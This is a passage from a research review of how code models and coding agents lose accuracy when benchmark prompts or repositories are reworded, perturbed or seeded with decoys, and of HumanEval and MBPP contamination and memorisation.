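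SWE-chat is a limited sample of programmers, since its users are early adopters working on open-source projects. Language models labelled its prompts and sessions, though the researchers checked the labels against human ones. None of its four sets of labels covers spelling, grammar or phrasing. However, the prompts are available, so a researcher could count how often each of NLPerturbator's 18 categories occurs in them. Those counts would provide estimates of wᵢ for at least one group of users.

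## How far do pass rates fall, and which changes matter most?

Wang and colleagues ran ReCode on nine open models from 2021 and 2022. Six were CodeGen models with 2, 6 or 16 billion parameters. Each size came in a "multi" version, trained on several programming languages, and a "mono" version, trained further on Python. The other three were InCoder-1B, InCoder-6B and GPT-J-6B, a general language model. All nine are weak by later standards. The best solved 30.5% of HumanEval, and GPT-4 solved 88.4% a year later.

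The table gives results for four of the nine, in percentages. For each family, it lists RP, with RD in brackets.

| Benchmark and model | Nominal, ordinary prompt | Docstring | Function name | Nominal, partial code | Syntax | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen-2B-mono | 23.2 | 12.2 (47) | 14.0 (39) | 40.2 | 11.0 (73) | 26.8 (33) |
| HumanEval, CodeGen-16B-mono | 30.5 | 12.8 (58) | 21.3 (30) | 54.9 | 15.9 (71) | 35.4 (36) |
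| HumanEval, InCoder-6B | 15.2 | 6.7 (56) | 9.8 (36) | 32.3 | 7.9 (75) | 17.1 (47) |
| HumanEval, GPT-J-6B | 12.2 | 3.7 (70) | 7.3 (40) | 25.0 | 7.9 (68) | 10.4 (59) |
| MBPP, CodeGen-2B-mono | 31.7 | 13.7 (57) | 22.1 (30) | 45.0 | 2.7 (94) | 33.3 (26) |
| MBPP, CodeGen-16B-mono | 40.7 | 16.3 (60) | 27.9 (31) | 57.1 | 3.8 (93) | 40.3 (29) |
| MBPP, InCoder-6B | 19.9 | 3.1 (85) | 8.7 (56) | 29.2 | 0.6 (98) | 13.0 (55) |
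| MBPP, GPT-J-6B | 13.3 | 1.3 (90) | 4.3 (68) | 17.6 | 0.4 (98) | 8.0 (54) |

Averaged over all nine models, the syntax family had the largest RD, at 73% on HumanEval and 93% on MBPP. Docstring changes came next (61% and 75%), followed by layout (43% and 46%) and function names (42% and 47%). Wang and colleagues concluded that code models are most sensitive to syntax changes, and that this shows their understanding of syntax is seriously limited.

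### Dead code and the syntax result

Of the six syntax changes, dead code accounts for nearly all of the drop. On HumanEval, dead code alone gives the same RP as the whole syntax family for six of the nine models. For the other three, the difference is one or two tasks.

Without dead code, the syntax family would not have had the largest RD for CodeGen-16B-mono on HumanEval. The model solved 90 tasks from the unaltered partial code. Its RP and RR for each of the other syntax changes limit how many of those 90 the change can have broken: at most 6 for switching loops, 7 for swapping operands, 7 for CodeBERT's variable names, 10 for `VAR_0` and 16 for random names. Even if no two changes broke the same task, they broke at most 46 tasks, an RD of 51%, which is below the model's docstring RD of 58%. On MBPP, the same calculation gives limits too loose to settle the order.

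The table compares the 17 random changes, which have five versions each, by their RD averaged over the nine models.

| Random change | Family | RD, HumanEval (%) | RD, MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | Syntax | 72 | 93 |
| Random capitals | Docstring | 45 | 50 |
| Extra or missing spaces | Docstring | 41 | 44 |
| Synonym in place of a word | Docstring | 39 | 58 |
| Wrong key | Docstring | 36 | 48 |
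| Swapped letters | Docstring | 32 | 39 |
| Synonym next to a word | Docstring | 32 | 44 |
| Random variable name | Syntax | 29 | 33 |
| Random blank lines | Layout | 23 | 34 |
| Synonym in place of a word | Function name | 17 | 8 |
| Random capitals | Function name | 16 | 10 |
| Wrong key | Function name | 15 | 6 |
| `for` and `while` loops switched | Syntax | 11 | 10 |
| Different word forms | Docstring | 10 | 11 |
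| Swapped letters | Function name | 10 | 7 |
| Operands swapped | Syntax | 6 | 0 |
| Different word forms | Function name | 2 | 3 |

Adding dead code lowers pass rates most, followed by changes that garble or reword the description. Three of the four random syntax changes leave the program's logic easy to see, and they do less harm than most typos. Swapping operands did not lower the pass rate on MBPP.

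Wang and colleagues also report that models are less robust on MBPP, and suggest this is because its code style is more varied, with one-space indentation, for example. For syntax, the gap between the benchmarks comes almost entirely from dead code, some of which makes the prompt impossible to complete. The docstring gap is harder to dismiss, possibly because an MBPP description is usually a single sentence, so a misleading synonym damages a larger share of the information in the prompt.

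### Three failures

Wang and colleagues print three examples in which CodeGen-16B-mono solved the original HumanEval prompt and failed the variant. The first is `change_base`, the base-conversion task whose variant contains a dead loop with a copied `return`:

```python
    ret = ""
    while x > 0:
        for _i_3 in range(0):
            return ret
```

The model completed the original prompt with the two missing lines of the loop and the final return, but it added only an empty line to the variant before stopping. Since nothing in the loop reduces `x`, the function runs forever on any positive number. Wang and colleagues suspect that the inserted `return` misled the model, which is plausible because functions often end with one. They add that dead code does the most harm when the model has to start writing directly after it.

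This prompt is valid, unlike the variants with a stray `break`. A programmer could ignore the two lines and finish the loop, so the failure is the model's fault. But a programmer seems very unlikely to leave such a loop there, so the example is better evidence of how the model continues code than of what its users would experience.

The second failure came from adding just a blank line at the end of the partial code for `sum_squares`. The model still wrote the branch that cubes some entries but left out the one that keeps the rest unchanged. For the list [1, 2, 3], its function returns 1 instead of the 6 given in the docstring.

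Wang and colleagues list the blank line among the three changes that cause significant drops, but it hardly affected the model in their own example, which had an RD of 2.2% on HumanEval, a net loss of two tasks. CodeGen-6B-mono was far more sensitive. On MBPP it solved 521 tasks from the original partial code and 369 with the blank line, an RD of 29%. Because this change has only one version, the RR of 19.5% splits exactly into 171 tasks lost and 19 gained. Chance would produce an even split, so this is some of the clearest evidence of fragility in the paper.

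In the third example, wrong-key typos changed the description of `truncate_number`, which should return the decimal part of a number. The model's code subtracts the whole part and then adds it back, so the function returns its input. The prompt still included the worked example, in which 3.5 gives 0.5.

### Model size

Wang and colleagues found that larger models in the same family usually have a higher RP. Averaged over both benchmarks and all four families of changes, RP rose from 17% for CodeGen-2B-mono to 22% for CodeGen-16B-mono. RR also rose, from 28% to 36%, which they took as a sign that larger models may overfit, that is, rely on accidental features of familiar prompts.

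The larger model's higher nominal pass rate could explain both trends. Averaged over the same settings, that rate rose from 35% to 46%, about the same proportional increase as in RP and RR. RD, which is measured relative to the nominal pass rate, changed little. It averaged 50% for the 2-billion-parameter mono model, 57% for the 6-billion model and 51% for the 16-billion one. For the multi models, it averaged 62%, 62% and 59%. InCoder improved more clearly, with RD falling from 70% at one billion parameters to 64% at six billion.

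Extra training on Python seems to have mattered more than size. At every size, the mono version of CodeGen had a lower average RD than the multi version, by 6 to 12 points. Wang and colleagues emphasise the diversity of the training data as a reason why CodeGen did better than InCoder and GPT-J at the same size, but the evidence for this is weaker. Under all docstring changes on HumanEval, CodeGen-6B-multi solved 12 tasks and InCoder-6B solved 11. The mono version solved 17, but its advantage may come from the extra Python training.

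### Java, C++ and JavaScript

Rabbi and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) asked whether ReCode's results hold outside Python. They used HumanEval-X, which has the HumanEval tasks in several languages, and translated the EvalPlus tests into Java, C++ and JavaScript. They dropped tests that depend on Python's flexible types or very large integers, leaving an average of 710 to 748 tests per task. They also revised 30 to 50 reference solutions in each language because the originals failed on unusual inputs.

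Four of their six models overlap with ReCode's. The other two, Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, are newer and much stronger. The table gives RD as percentages for Java, C++ and JavaScript, in that order.

| Model | Docstring | Function name | Syntax | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder-1B | 88 / 71 / 60 | 92 / 66 / 29 | 31 / 80 / 36 | 53 / 73 / 33 |
| InCoder-6B | 78 / 48 / 60 | 64 / 41 / 46 | 42 / 68 / 38 | 36 / 57 / 31 |
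| CodeGen-2B-multi | 56 / 57 / 64 | 40 / 53 / 45 | 43 / 62 / 46 | 35 / 38 / 28 |
| CodeGen-6B-multi | 66 / 50 / 63 | 64 / 41 / 44 | 49 / 64 / 45 | 37 / 46 / 37 |
| Magicoder | 33 / 32 / 41 | 19 / 19 / 24 | 34 / 26 / 29 | 9 / 17 / 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 52 / 34 / 42 | 45 / 20 / 33 | 29 / 39 / 43 | 10 / 19 / 19 |

These scores measure something milder than ReCode's, although they look comparable. On Java, Magicoder solved 4% of tasks with dead code inserted, so under ReCode's rule its RP for the whole syntax family could be at most 4%. Rabbi and colleagues report 57%, the average over the six syntax changes. Their other family scores also match averages over single changes, so they take the worst case only within each change.

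Rabbi and colleagues conclude that changes to wording are at least as disruptive as changes to syntax, while ReCode ranks syntax changes as the most disruptive. Most of this apparent disagreement comes from how the two studies combine their scores. If ReCode's single-change results are averaged the way Rabbi and colleagues average theirs, docstring changes are slightly more disruptive than syntax changes, with a mean RD of 26% against 23% on HumanEval and 30% against 26% on MBPP.

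Dead code was again the worst syntax change for every model in every language, with an RD between 75% and 96%. Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder coped no better with it than the older, much weaker models, although Magicoder lost only about 11% to 26% under each of the other syntax changes. The prompts themselves may therefore be at fault. The printed JavaScript example inserts a `while (false)` loop that contains only the comparison `j < numbers.length`. JavaScript accepts this, but a Java compiler rejects both the loop and the bare comparison. If the Java variants have the same form, no model could complete them into code that compiles.

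In Rabbi and colleagues' results, RD averaged over all models and families was 46% for Java, 47% for C++ and 39% for JavaScript. C++ did worst when the prompt contained partial code, and Java did worst when the changes affected the description or the function name. These results only partly support the paper's description of Java as the most resilient language and C++ as the most fragile. Elsewhere, the paper says that Java has the largest drops for the stronger models, which fits Qwen2.5-Coder's docstring and function-name results but few of Magicoder's.

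Some of the baselines are also odd. Giving CodeGen-6B-multi half of the solution raised its pass rate from 15% to 55% on Java and from 14% to 44% on JavaScript, but only from 13% to 20% on C++. This may indicate a problem with how the C++ prompts were cut or graded, which makes the C++ results for syntax and layout less certain. On Java, splitting one long line in two cut CodeGen-2B-multi's pass rate from 56% to 2%, while InCoder-6B lost only a few points. The two models are similarly strong, so the difference could as easily come from how their output was processed as from the models themselves.

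Sampling at a temperature of 0.2 can also lower these scores, even without any rewording. The past-tense change gives a rough idea of how much, because it barely alters most prompts. In ReCode's greedy runs on HumanEval, it had an average RD of 3%, but here it lowered Magicoder's score by 19% on Java, 21% on C++ and 27% on JavaScript. Some of that loss may be real, because the script sometimes garbles a phrase, turning "a given prefix" into "a gave prefix". But Magicoder's drops for function names, at 19%, 19% and 24%, are no larger, so they are weak evidence that renaming a function hurts the model. Wrong-key typos in the docstring caused much larger drops of 39%, 38% and 51%.

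For the four older models, Rabbi and colleagues also ran Fisher's exact test, which estimates how likely a difference between two pass rates would be by chance. Nine of the 12 results for function names had a probability above 0.05, the usual cut-off for significance. The smallest models solve so few tasks that their percentages mean little. InCoder-1B solved about 2% of the Java tasks from the original prompts, or three or four, so its RD of 88% comes from losing only a few programs.

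Using the larger, translated EvalPlus test set instead of the original HumanEval-X tests changed the drops only slightly. Magicoder's docstring RD on Java, for example, was 33% with the EvalPlus tests and 30% with the original ones. For Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, all 12 nominal pass rates, covering three languages and two kinds of prompt, are exactly two points higher with the original tests. Two test suites rarely differ so evenly, so this comparison is worth checking against the released data.

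The study's results on model size agree with ReCode's RD figures. Going from 2 to 6 billion parameters worsened CodeGen's RD in seven of the 12 combinations of language and family, but going from 1 to 6 billion improved InCoder's in eight. With only two pairs of models, the safest reading is that size has no reliable effect within this range. Training made a bigger difference. InCoder-6B, CodeGen-6B-multi and Magicoder are about the same size, but Magicoder's drops are far smaller in most columns, which Rabbi and colleagues attribute to its training on instructions built from varied open-source code.

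### Characters, words and sentences

*Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) groups changes by how much text they affect (character, word or sentence) and by their target (the code, the task description or the comments). It combines ReCode's changes with six from OpenAttack, a toolkit for attacking language models, including some that alter characters and words together. About 62% of the prompts had only a description and the opening lines of the code, and 38% also had partial code. The models tested were CodeGen, InCoder, GPT-J, CodeLlama and Llama 3.

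Sentence-level changes affected the models least and word-level changes affected them most, while character-level changes had mixed results. ReCode's docstring results roughly fit this pattern. Back-translation, its main sentence-level change, had an average RD of 15% on HumanEval and 4% on MBPP, compared with 39% and 58% for synonym substitution and between 32% and 50% for character-level typos.

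Synonym and typo changes are tested with five versions each, and back-translation with one. If the five versions failed independently, an RD of 39% would mean a loss of about 9% per version, less than the 15% for back-translation. Failures on versions of the same task tend to coincide, so the true loss per version is higher than 9%, but the published figures do not show by how much. On MBPP the gap is too wide for the number of versions to matter, since even independent failures would mean a loss of about 16% per synonym version. NLPerturbator, which scored one version of every change, found the largest average drop from turning instructions into questions, which is a sentence-level change. The ranking by level therefore depends on the benchmark and on which sentence-level change is tested.

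A better-supported reason to treat word-level changes as a separate problem is that typos are easier to undo than badly chosen synonyms. Rabbi and colleagues saw this when they asked Magicoder to correct the spelling and grammar of each altered docstring before writing the code. The table gives the share of cases in which the correction altered the outcome, averaged over the ten docstring changes.

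| Language | Failed before, passed after (%) | Passed before, failed after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 11.7 | 4.6 |
| Java | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| C++ | 6.4 | 4.3 |

The net gain was about seven points in JavaScript and about two in the other languages, and most of it came from prompts with surface damage such as stray spaces. Prompts reworded with synonyms or back-translation improved little and sometimes got worse, because they had no visible errors to correct. Generating the code again at the same temperature would also make some failing tasks pass and some passing tasks fail, so the gains in Java and C++ may be partly chance.

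Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that models specialised in one programming language were sometimes more resilient than multilingual ones, which matches the gap between the mono and multi versions of CodeGen. In some tests, Llama 3, a general model, was more robust than CodeLlama, which is specialised in code. Training on code in general may therefore help robustness less than training on the particular language.

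All the models in these three studies are open-weight, and none is a 2026 frontier model. Rabbi and colleagues left out GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, and thought that larger models with more instruction tuning might handle surface changes better. Magicoder's results on layout changes are consistent with this, with drops of 9% to 17% compared with 31% to 57% for InCoder-6B. Its drops on docstring changes are still large, at 32% to 41%, though an unknown part of them is due to random sampling.

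## How much of the drop comes from short, familiar benchmark prompts?

Nearly all the pass rates so far come from HumanEval and MBPP, whose prompts are short and have been public since 2021. Pass rates may drop after rewording because the model is sensitive to wording, which is how Wang and colleagues interpret their results. The model may instead have memorised the task during training, so it can reproduce the solution from the original prompt but not from a rewritten one. Or the prompt may be so short that almost any change removes information needed to solve the task, in which case a programmer would struggle too.

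These explanations make different predictions for new tasks and long prompts.

| Explanation of the drop | Old task, short prompt | New task, short prompt | New task, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to wording | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Memorised task | Drop | Little or no drop | Little or no drop |
| Prompt too short | Drop | Drop | Little or no drop |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Memorisation could also make the drop smaller, since a model that has memorised a task well might recognise it even from a garbled prompt.

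### The same rewrites on short and long prompts

Akli and colleagues compared HumanEval with LiveCodeBench, using the 1,055 newest problems from three programming contest sites. HumanEval docstrings average 231 characters, while a LiveCodeBench problem includes a full description, input limits, input and output formats, and several worked examples with explanations. Much of this information overlaps, so a reader who misses a detail in one part can often find it in another.

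The evaluation covered eight open code models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, along with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini, which had also written the variants. Each model wrote one program per prompt with greedy decoding.

Each task had up to three variants, which made the wording vaguer, removed a requirement, or added typos and formatting noise. The HumanEval task `intersperse`, for example, asks the model to insert a number "between every two consecutive elements" of a list. The vaguer variant renames the function `place_between` and asks for a value "between neighboring entries of the provided sequence". The variant with a requirement removed only asks the model to insert the number "into the input list".

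| Change | Average fall on HumanEval (points) | Average fall on LiveCodeBench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer words | 7.1 | 0.2 |
| One requirement removed | 11.8 | 0.9 |
| Formatting noise | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The individual results for formatting noise on HumanEval average about 1.1 points, not the published 1.5, but this hardly affects the comparison.

Removing a requirement changes the task, so the 11.8 points don't measure robustness to rewording. In `intersperse`, a model can recover the missing condition from the worked example, which still shows where the number should go. In the LiveCodeBench problem about arrays in which no two elements sum to k, the variant drops the words "distinct positive". Read literally, it allows negative numbers, so there is no smallest sum, and a model that follows the new wording fails the old tests.

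*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, made the short task descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and pass rates fell by 20 to 40 points. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a triangular prism. Without the word "triangular", the model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input, which is a sensible answer to the changed prompt.

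### Lower pass rates leave less room to fall

The ten models solved an average of 73% of HumanEval from the original prompts, but only 24% of LiveCodeBench. StarCoder2-15B solved 6.8% of LiveCodeBench, so it couldn't have lost 7.1 points even by failing every problem. Dividing each drop by the original pass rate makes the comparison fairer. By that measure, vaguer words lowered the pass rate by about 10% on HumanEval and 1% on LiveCodeBench, and removing a requirement lowered it by about 16% and 4%. Formatting noise reduced it by 1% to 2% on both, so LiveCodeBench's longer prompts gave no visible protection against it.

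Akli and colleagues also counted how many tasks each model stopped solving and how many it started solving when the prompt changed. The table gives the averages per model for prompts with vaguer words, with percentages calculated from the published pass rates.

| | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Solved from the original prompt | 120 of 164 | 258 of 1,055 |
| Lost after rewording | 19.5 (16% of those solved) | 43.0 (17% of those solved) |
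| Gained after rewording | 7.9 (18% of those failed) | 41.1 (5% of those failed) |
| Gains per loss, averaged over models | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The 0.99 is the mean of the ten models' gain-to-loss ratios, and dividing total gains by total losses gives 0.96. Either way, gains and losses on LiveCodeBench nearly cancel out. Akli and colleagues conclude that long prompts are robust overall because they contain redundant information, and that the small net change is the result of two large, opposing effects.

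The losses don't fit the first part of that conclusion. Vaguer words broke about one in six of the tasks the models had solved on both benchmarks, but the share should have been smaller on LiveCodeBench if the redundancy in its longer prompts protected the models. The two strongest models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, did worse on the long prompts, each losing about 8% of the HumanEval tasks they had solved and 11% to 12% of the LiveCodeBench ones. Gains offset the losses on LiveCodeBench mostly because it is harder. The models failed about 800 of its problems with the original prompts, against 44 on HumanEval, so solving even a small share of those after the rewrite was enough.

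Redundancy may still have reduced the losses on LiveCodeBench, because a model that can only just solve a hard problem is more likely to fail it after any edit. When requirements were removed, 20% of solved tasks were lost on HumanEval and 15% on LiveCodeBench, which fits a modest protective effect.

The losses from formatting noise give a rough idea of how many losses any edit would cause. Akli and colleagues report test coverage for 1,001 gains and 1,154 losses on LiveCodeBench. Vaguer words and removed requirements together account for 705 of the gains and 816 of the losses, so the other 296 gains and 338 losses presumably come from formatting noise. If so, typos and stray symbols broke about 13% of solved problems, not far below the 17% for vaguer words. Most of the gains and losses on LiveCodeBench may therefore have little to do with vagueness.

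### Paraphrasing and renaming

The vaguer variants reword the description and rename the function, so Akli and colleagues also ran HumanEval with the new description and the old function name. On average, the new description cost 3.9 points and the new name another 3.2. (The printed split for DeepSeek-Coder-33B doesn't match its scores, so these averages use the scores.)

The models differed widely in how much each change lowered their scores. StarCoder2-15B lost 11.0 points from the paraphrase and 0.6 from the new name. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.6 points from the paraphrase and then lost 7.3 from the new name. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B also lost far more from the new name (9.1 points) than from the paraphrase (3.1).

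Akli and colleagues interpret the losses from renaming as a sign that smaller models use function names to retrieve memorised solutions. Claude's result suggests that size isn't what matters. The short-prompt explanation also predicts a loss, because a vaguer name removes information. `place_between` is about as clear as `intersperse`, but other new names may be less clear than the originals. Grading could also have contributed, since Akli and colleagues left the tests unchanged and a test that calls the old name would reject a correct program that uses the new one. This can't have happened on most tasks, because pass rates would have collapsed, but a few cases would be enough to affect a difference of three points.

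### A deleted bound and a better algorithm

Some models solved a problem only after it had lost a requirement. One LiveCodeBench problem describes cities joined by roads and asks for the shortest journey that visits all of them. A journey that returned to the start would use every road twice. A journey that doesn't have to return can save the length of the longest route between any two cities, so the answer is twice the total road length minus the length of that route.

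In the worked example, the roads add up to 9 and the longest route is 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. Given the original prompt, the model subtracted the longest single road, 4, and got 14. When Akli and colleagues deleted the line limiting each road's length to 10⁹, the model searched for the longest route and solved the problem.

They suggest that the large number, together with a note in the examples that reads "Beware overflow", led the model to use a memorised shortcut that works only if every road meets at one city. A solver didn't much need the deleted line, since Python integers don't overflow. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and the model answered each prompt only once, so deleting an irrelevant line might also have changed the answer.

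Akli and colleagues sorted all 54 of Claude Sonnet 4's gains from removed requirements in this way. In 21, the deleted line seemed to have led the model to read the input in the wrong format, and in 19 it seemed to have suggested a wrong algorithm. They didn't sort the losses, so it's unclear whether the same kinds of cue also help models reach correct answers.

Akli and colleagues also argue that some original prompts systematically mislead models, because vaguer wording turned a failure into a success for at least two models on 69 LiveCodeBench problems. But about 58 such problems would be expected by chance if each model's gains fell on random problems. When requirements were removed, there were 27 such problems, compared with about 31 expected by chance. Akli and colleagues call their study exploratory and say that controlled experiments would be needed to confirm the causes.

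### Is redundancy the reason?

Akli and colleagues support the redundancy explanation with the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each part of the input feeds into the next computation. On HumanEval, 60% to 86% of the attention went to the description, while on LiveCodeBench, 30% to 50% went to the format specification and worked examples.

This is weak evidence. The weights come only from the models' last layer, at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own weights). By then, earlier layers have mixed information from different parts of the prompt. A large weight on the examples also doesn't show that the model would have failed without them. Deleting the examples from the reworded prompts and counting the extra failures would test whether the models depend on them.

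The two benchmarks differ in difficulty, age and format as well as length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of redundancy. The OpenAI model appears as GPT-5-mini in one table but as GPT-4o-mini in the table of gains and losses. The second name is probably a mistake, because the counts match GPT-5-mini's pass rates.

A cleaner experiment would keep the tasks the same and change only the length of the prompt. *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (2024) comes close. It rewords each HumanEval problem in two ways, one longer and one more concise. If short prompts were the main cause of drops, the longer version should cause a smaller drop. The difference was small, with models trained to follow instructions losing an average of 3.4% on the longer version and 4.0% on the shorter one. However, a longer rewording doesn't necessarily repeat information the way a contest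 problem does.

### HumanEval and MBPP in training data

HumanEval's hand-written tasks soon appeared in training data. *The Stack* (2022), which introduced a public collection of source code, reports a search of its Python training sets for the exact wording of HumanEval and MBPP prompts. Every set contained HumanEval prompts, and the sets that included code under all licences also contained MBPP prompts.

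*Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) used the reference solutions from HumanEval and MBPP as search queries and found traces of both benchmarks in The Stack, even after a filter had removed exact matches. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) cites overlaps of 18.9% of HumanEval with The Stack and 12.2% with The Pile, another large training collection. *MHPP* (2024) reports that a leakage detection tool found 65.4% of MBPP's test tasks to be contaminated. The likely reason is that the crowdworkers who wrote MBPP's tasks could consult the internet and nobody filtered out questions copied from websites.

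The presence of a task in training data doesn't show that a model memorised it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives more direct evidence from four base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new problem, and let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test problem as leaked only if it was not in the input and the model went on to write out its full prompt and reference solution.

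| Base model | HumanEval leaked (%) | MBPP leaked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 0.4 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 9.2 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble", from one of the original docstrings. Its rate for HumanEval+, which has the same prompts but rewritten reference solutions, was only 6.1%, as expected if it had memorised the original file. These rates are minimums because they exclude solutions that a model remembers in slightly different words. ERNIE-5.5-Flash solved every HumanEval problem in its ordinary evaluation, but its score fell to 3.7% when the researchers gave no credit for leaked tasks.

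### Does memorisation make a model fragile?

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that a model that has memorised a prompt gets abruptly worse when the prompt changes slightly, while a model that has learned the general method gets worse gradually. They paraphrased each coding task at five levels of increasing difference from the original, sampled three answers per level, and recorded the largest fall in quality between neighbouring levels. The eight open code models were more sensitive on MBPP than on the other code generation benchmarks, which included LBPP, a set of 161 tasks that were new when released in July 2024.

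That fits memorisation, but it fits the short-prompt explanation equally well, because MBPP also has some of the shortest descriptions. Djiré and colleagues note that high sensitivity may also mean the model lacks the knowledge to solve the paraphrased task. Low sensitivity doesn't prove general skill either, because a model that has seen many copies of a task may tolerate small changes to it.

*Code Roulette* found the opposite pattern. It tested four models on altered versions of 20 old problems from the contest site LeetCode, 20 that LeetCode posted in March 2025, and 22 open-ended tasks written for the paper. The models' programs changed least on the old problems, which the models had probably seen in training. Average similarity to the original programs fell below 0.5 after edits to about 10% of the prompt on the tasks written for the paper, but only after edits to more than half of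 it on the newer LeetCode problems.

This suggests that models can recognise familiar tasks from weak clues, which would make an old benchmark understate their sensitivity to prompt changes. But the study compared the programs' structure and didn't test whether they worked. The self-written tasks have many correct solutions, and similarity was only about 0.7 even when the prompt stayed the same, so some of the extra variation is to be expected.

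Another way to look for memorisation is to keep the wording familiar and change the task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, altered one piece of logic in each reference solution and wrote a matching prompt that closely resembled the old one. They then multiplied the relative drop in pass rate by the similarity between the model's new program and the old solution. The score is near 1 for a model that keeps giving the old answer and 0 for one that adapts. On MBPP+, the version of MBPP with more tests, the general Qwen2.5 models scored 0.07 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0 at 32 billion. Larger models in this family evidently don't just repeat MBPP solutions, though they adapted less well on BigCodeBench, which has harder tasks. A high score wouldn't prove that the task was in the training data, because a model can misread a small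 change for other reasons.

### Rewording newer contest problems

Contest problems that appeared after a model's training are the best check on memorisation, and because their prompts are long, they also test whether short benchmark prompts explain the drop. In *ELABORATION* (2025), models solved an average of 32.6% of contest problems that might have been in their training data and 23.3% of those that could not have been. The newer problems may also have been harder.

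LiveCodeBench dates its problems so that researchers can avoid testing a model on problems it saw in training, but this works only for problems published after the model's training data ends. Akli and colleagues gave all ten models the same 1,055 problems, although the models' training data ends at different times.

Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, rewrote 100 LiveCodeBench problems more heavily, for example by turning them into stories or moving them into another setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 90% of the originals and 63% of the stories, and its programs were often incomplete or solved a simpler problem. Other models seemed to improve; Qwen2.5-Coder solved 59% of the originals and 80% of the stories.

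The separate results for easy, medium and hard problems don't match these totals. They imply 61% for Qwen2.5-Coder, a gain of two points, and 41% for Claude, a much larger loss. Some rewrites also changed the task. When a language model rated how well each type of rewrite preserved the original logic, stories scored 8.9 out of 10 and added "distracting" constraints scored 3.8. The stories are therefore the fairest test, and they suggest that a long prompt does not guarantee stability, at least for one model.

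Retelling LiveCodeBench problems as stories also raised the pass rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, according to *StoryCoder* (2026). The comparison was with repeated attempts at the original prompt, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. However, the measure was pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if any of five programs is correct. Five different retellings may produce a wider range of programs than five attempts at one prompt, and so solve more problems even if no single retelling is better than the original.

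## What happens when an agent works in a rewritten repository?

In the tests described so far, the model sees the whole task in its prompt and answers with a program. A coding agent starts with a description of a problem and a repository, which is a software project with its history and may contain thousands of files. The agent has to find the relevant code before it can fix the problem. To test an agent's robustness, researchers usually leave the description unchanged and rewrite the repository.

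Rewriting a repository can have effects that rewriting a prompt can't. A model that completes a half-written function reads every altered line, while an agent may never open an altered file. The agent may also fix its own mistake after a failed test, or even undo the rewriting. But the rewriting can hide code the agent needs, which isn't a problem when the prompt contains all the code.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

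SWE-bench contains 2,294 real problem reports from 12 popular Python projects, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that human annotators approved. Verified became the standard test for coding agents, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from public and private projects. Frontier models' pass rate on the 731 tasks in Pro's public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited Pro for faulty tasks too.

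In both benchmarks the agent submits a patch, which is a list of its edits. *UTBoost* (2025) describes the two groups of unit tests that grade the patch. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the original project and must pass once the problem is fixed, and the PASS_TO_PASS tests already pass and must keep passing. An agent resolves a task if its patch passes both groups.

### Sampling rewritten repositories

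Mahmud and colleagues built their variants from random combinations of 14 code changes. They checked the changes by running three projects' test suites before and after applying them. Some changes resemble edits a developer might make while tidying up, such as splitting `if A and B` into two nested conditions. Others are meant to stress the agent, such as wrapping a condition in a double negation or breaking a string into two pieces joined by a plus sign.

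Two of the changes add decoys. A language model extracts method names and strings from the problem description, and the program then adds either a method that has one of those names but does nothing, or an unused variable that holds one of the strings. An agent that searches the project for words from the description will find the decoys along with the real code.

To build a variant, the sampler draws three of the 14 changes. For each one, it draws a probability between 0 and 1 and includes each source file with that probability, so a change may affect a few files or nearly all. It always includes the files that the reference fix edits. Within a file, it rewrites 70% of the places where the change could apply. It doesn't change the test files, so the grading stays the same. The changes target about 7% of a project's lines in a typical task.

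The sampler doesn't use the agent's responses, so Mahmud and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds on the harm that such changes can do. That is right for an attacker, who could search for worse variants. It is less clear for ordinary differences between codebases, because the sampler always alters the code that needs fixing and copies its decoys from the problem description, and few real projects would contain anything similar.

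### Why each variant gets one run

The study covers 28 tasks from Verified and 26 from Pro. It tests Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B, each inside two scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools. The mini-SWE agent scaffold provides only a command line, while OpenCode adds separate tools for reading, searching and editing, and can hand work to subagents. This makes 16 configurations of model, scaffold and benchmark. For each task in a configuration, the agent ran 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants, for about 17,000 runs.

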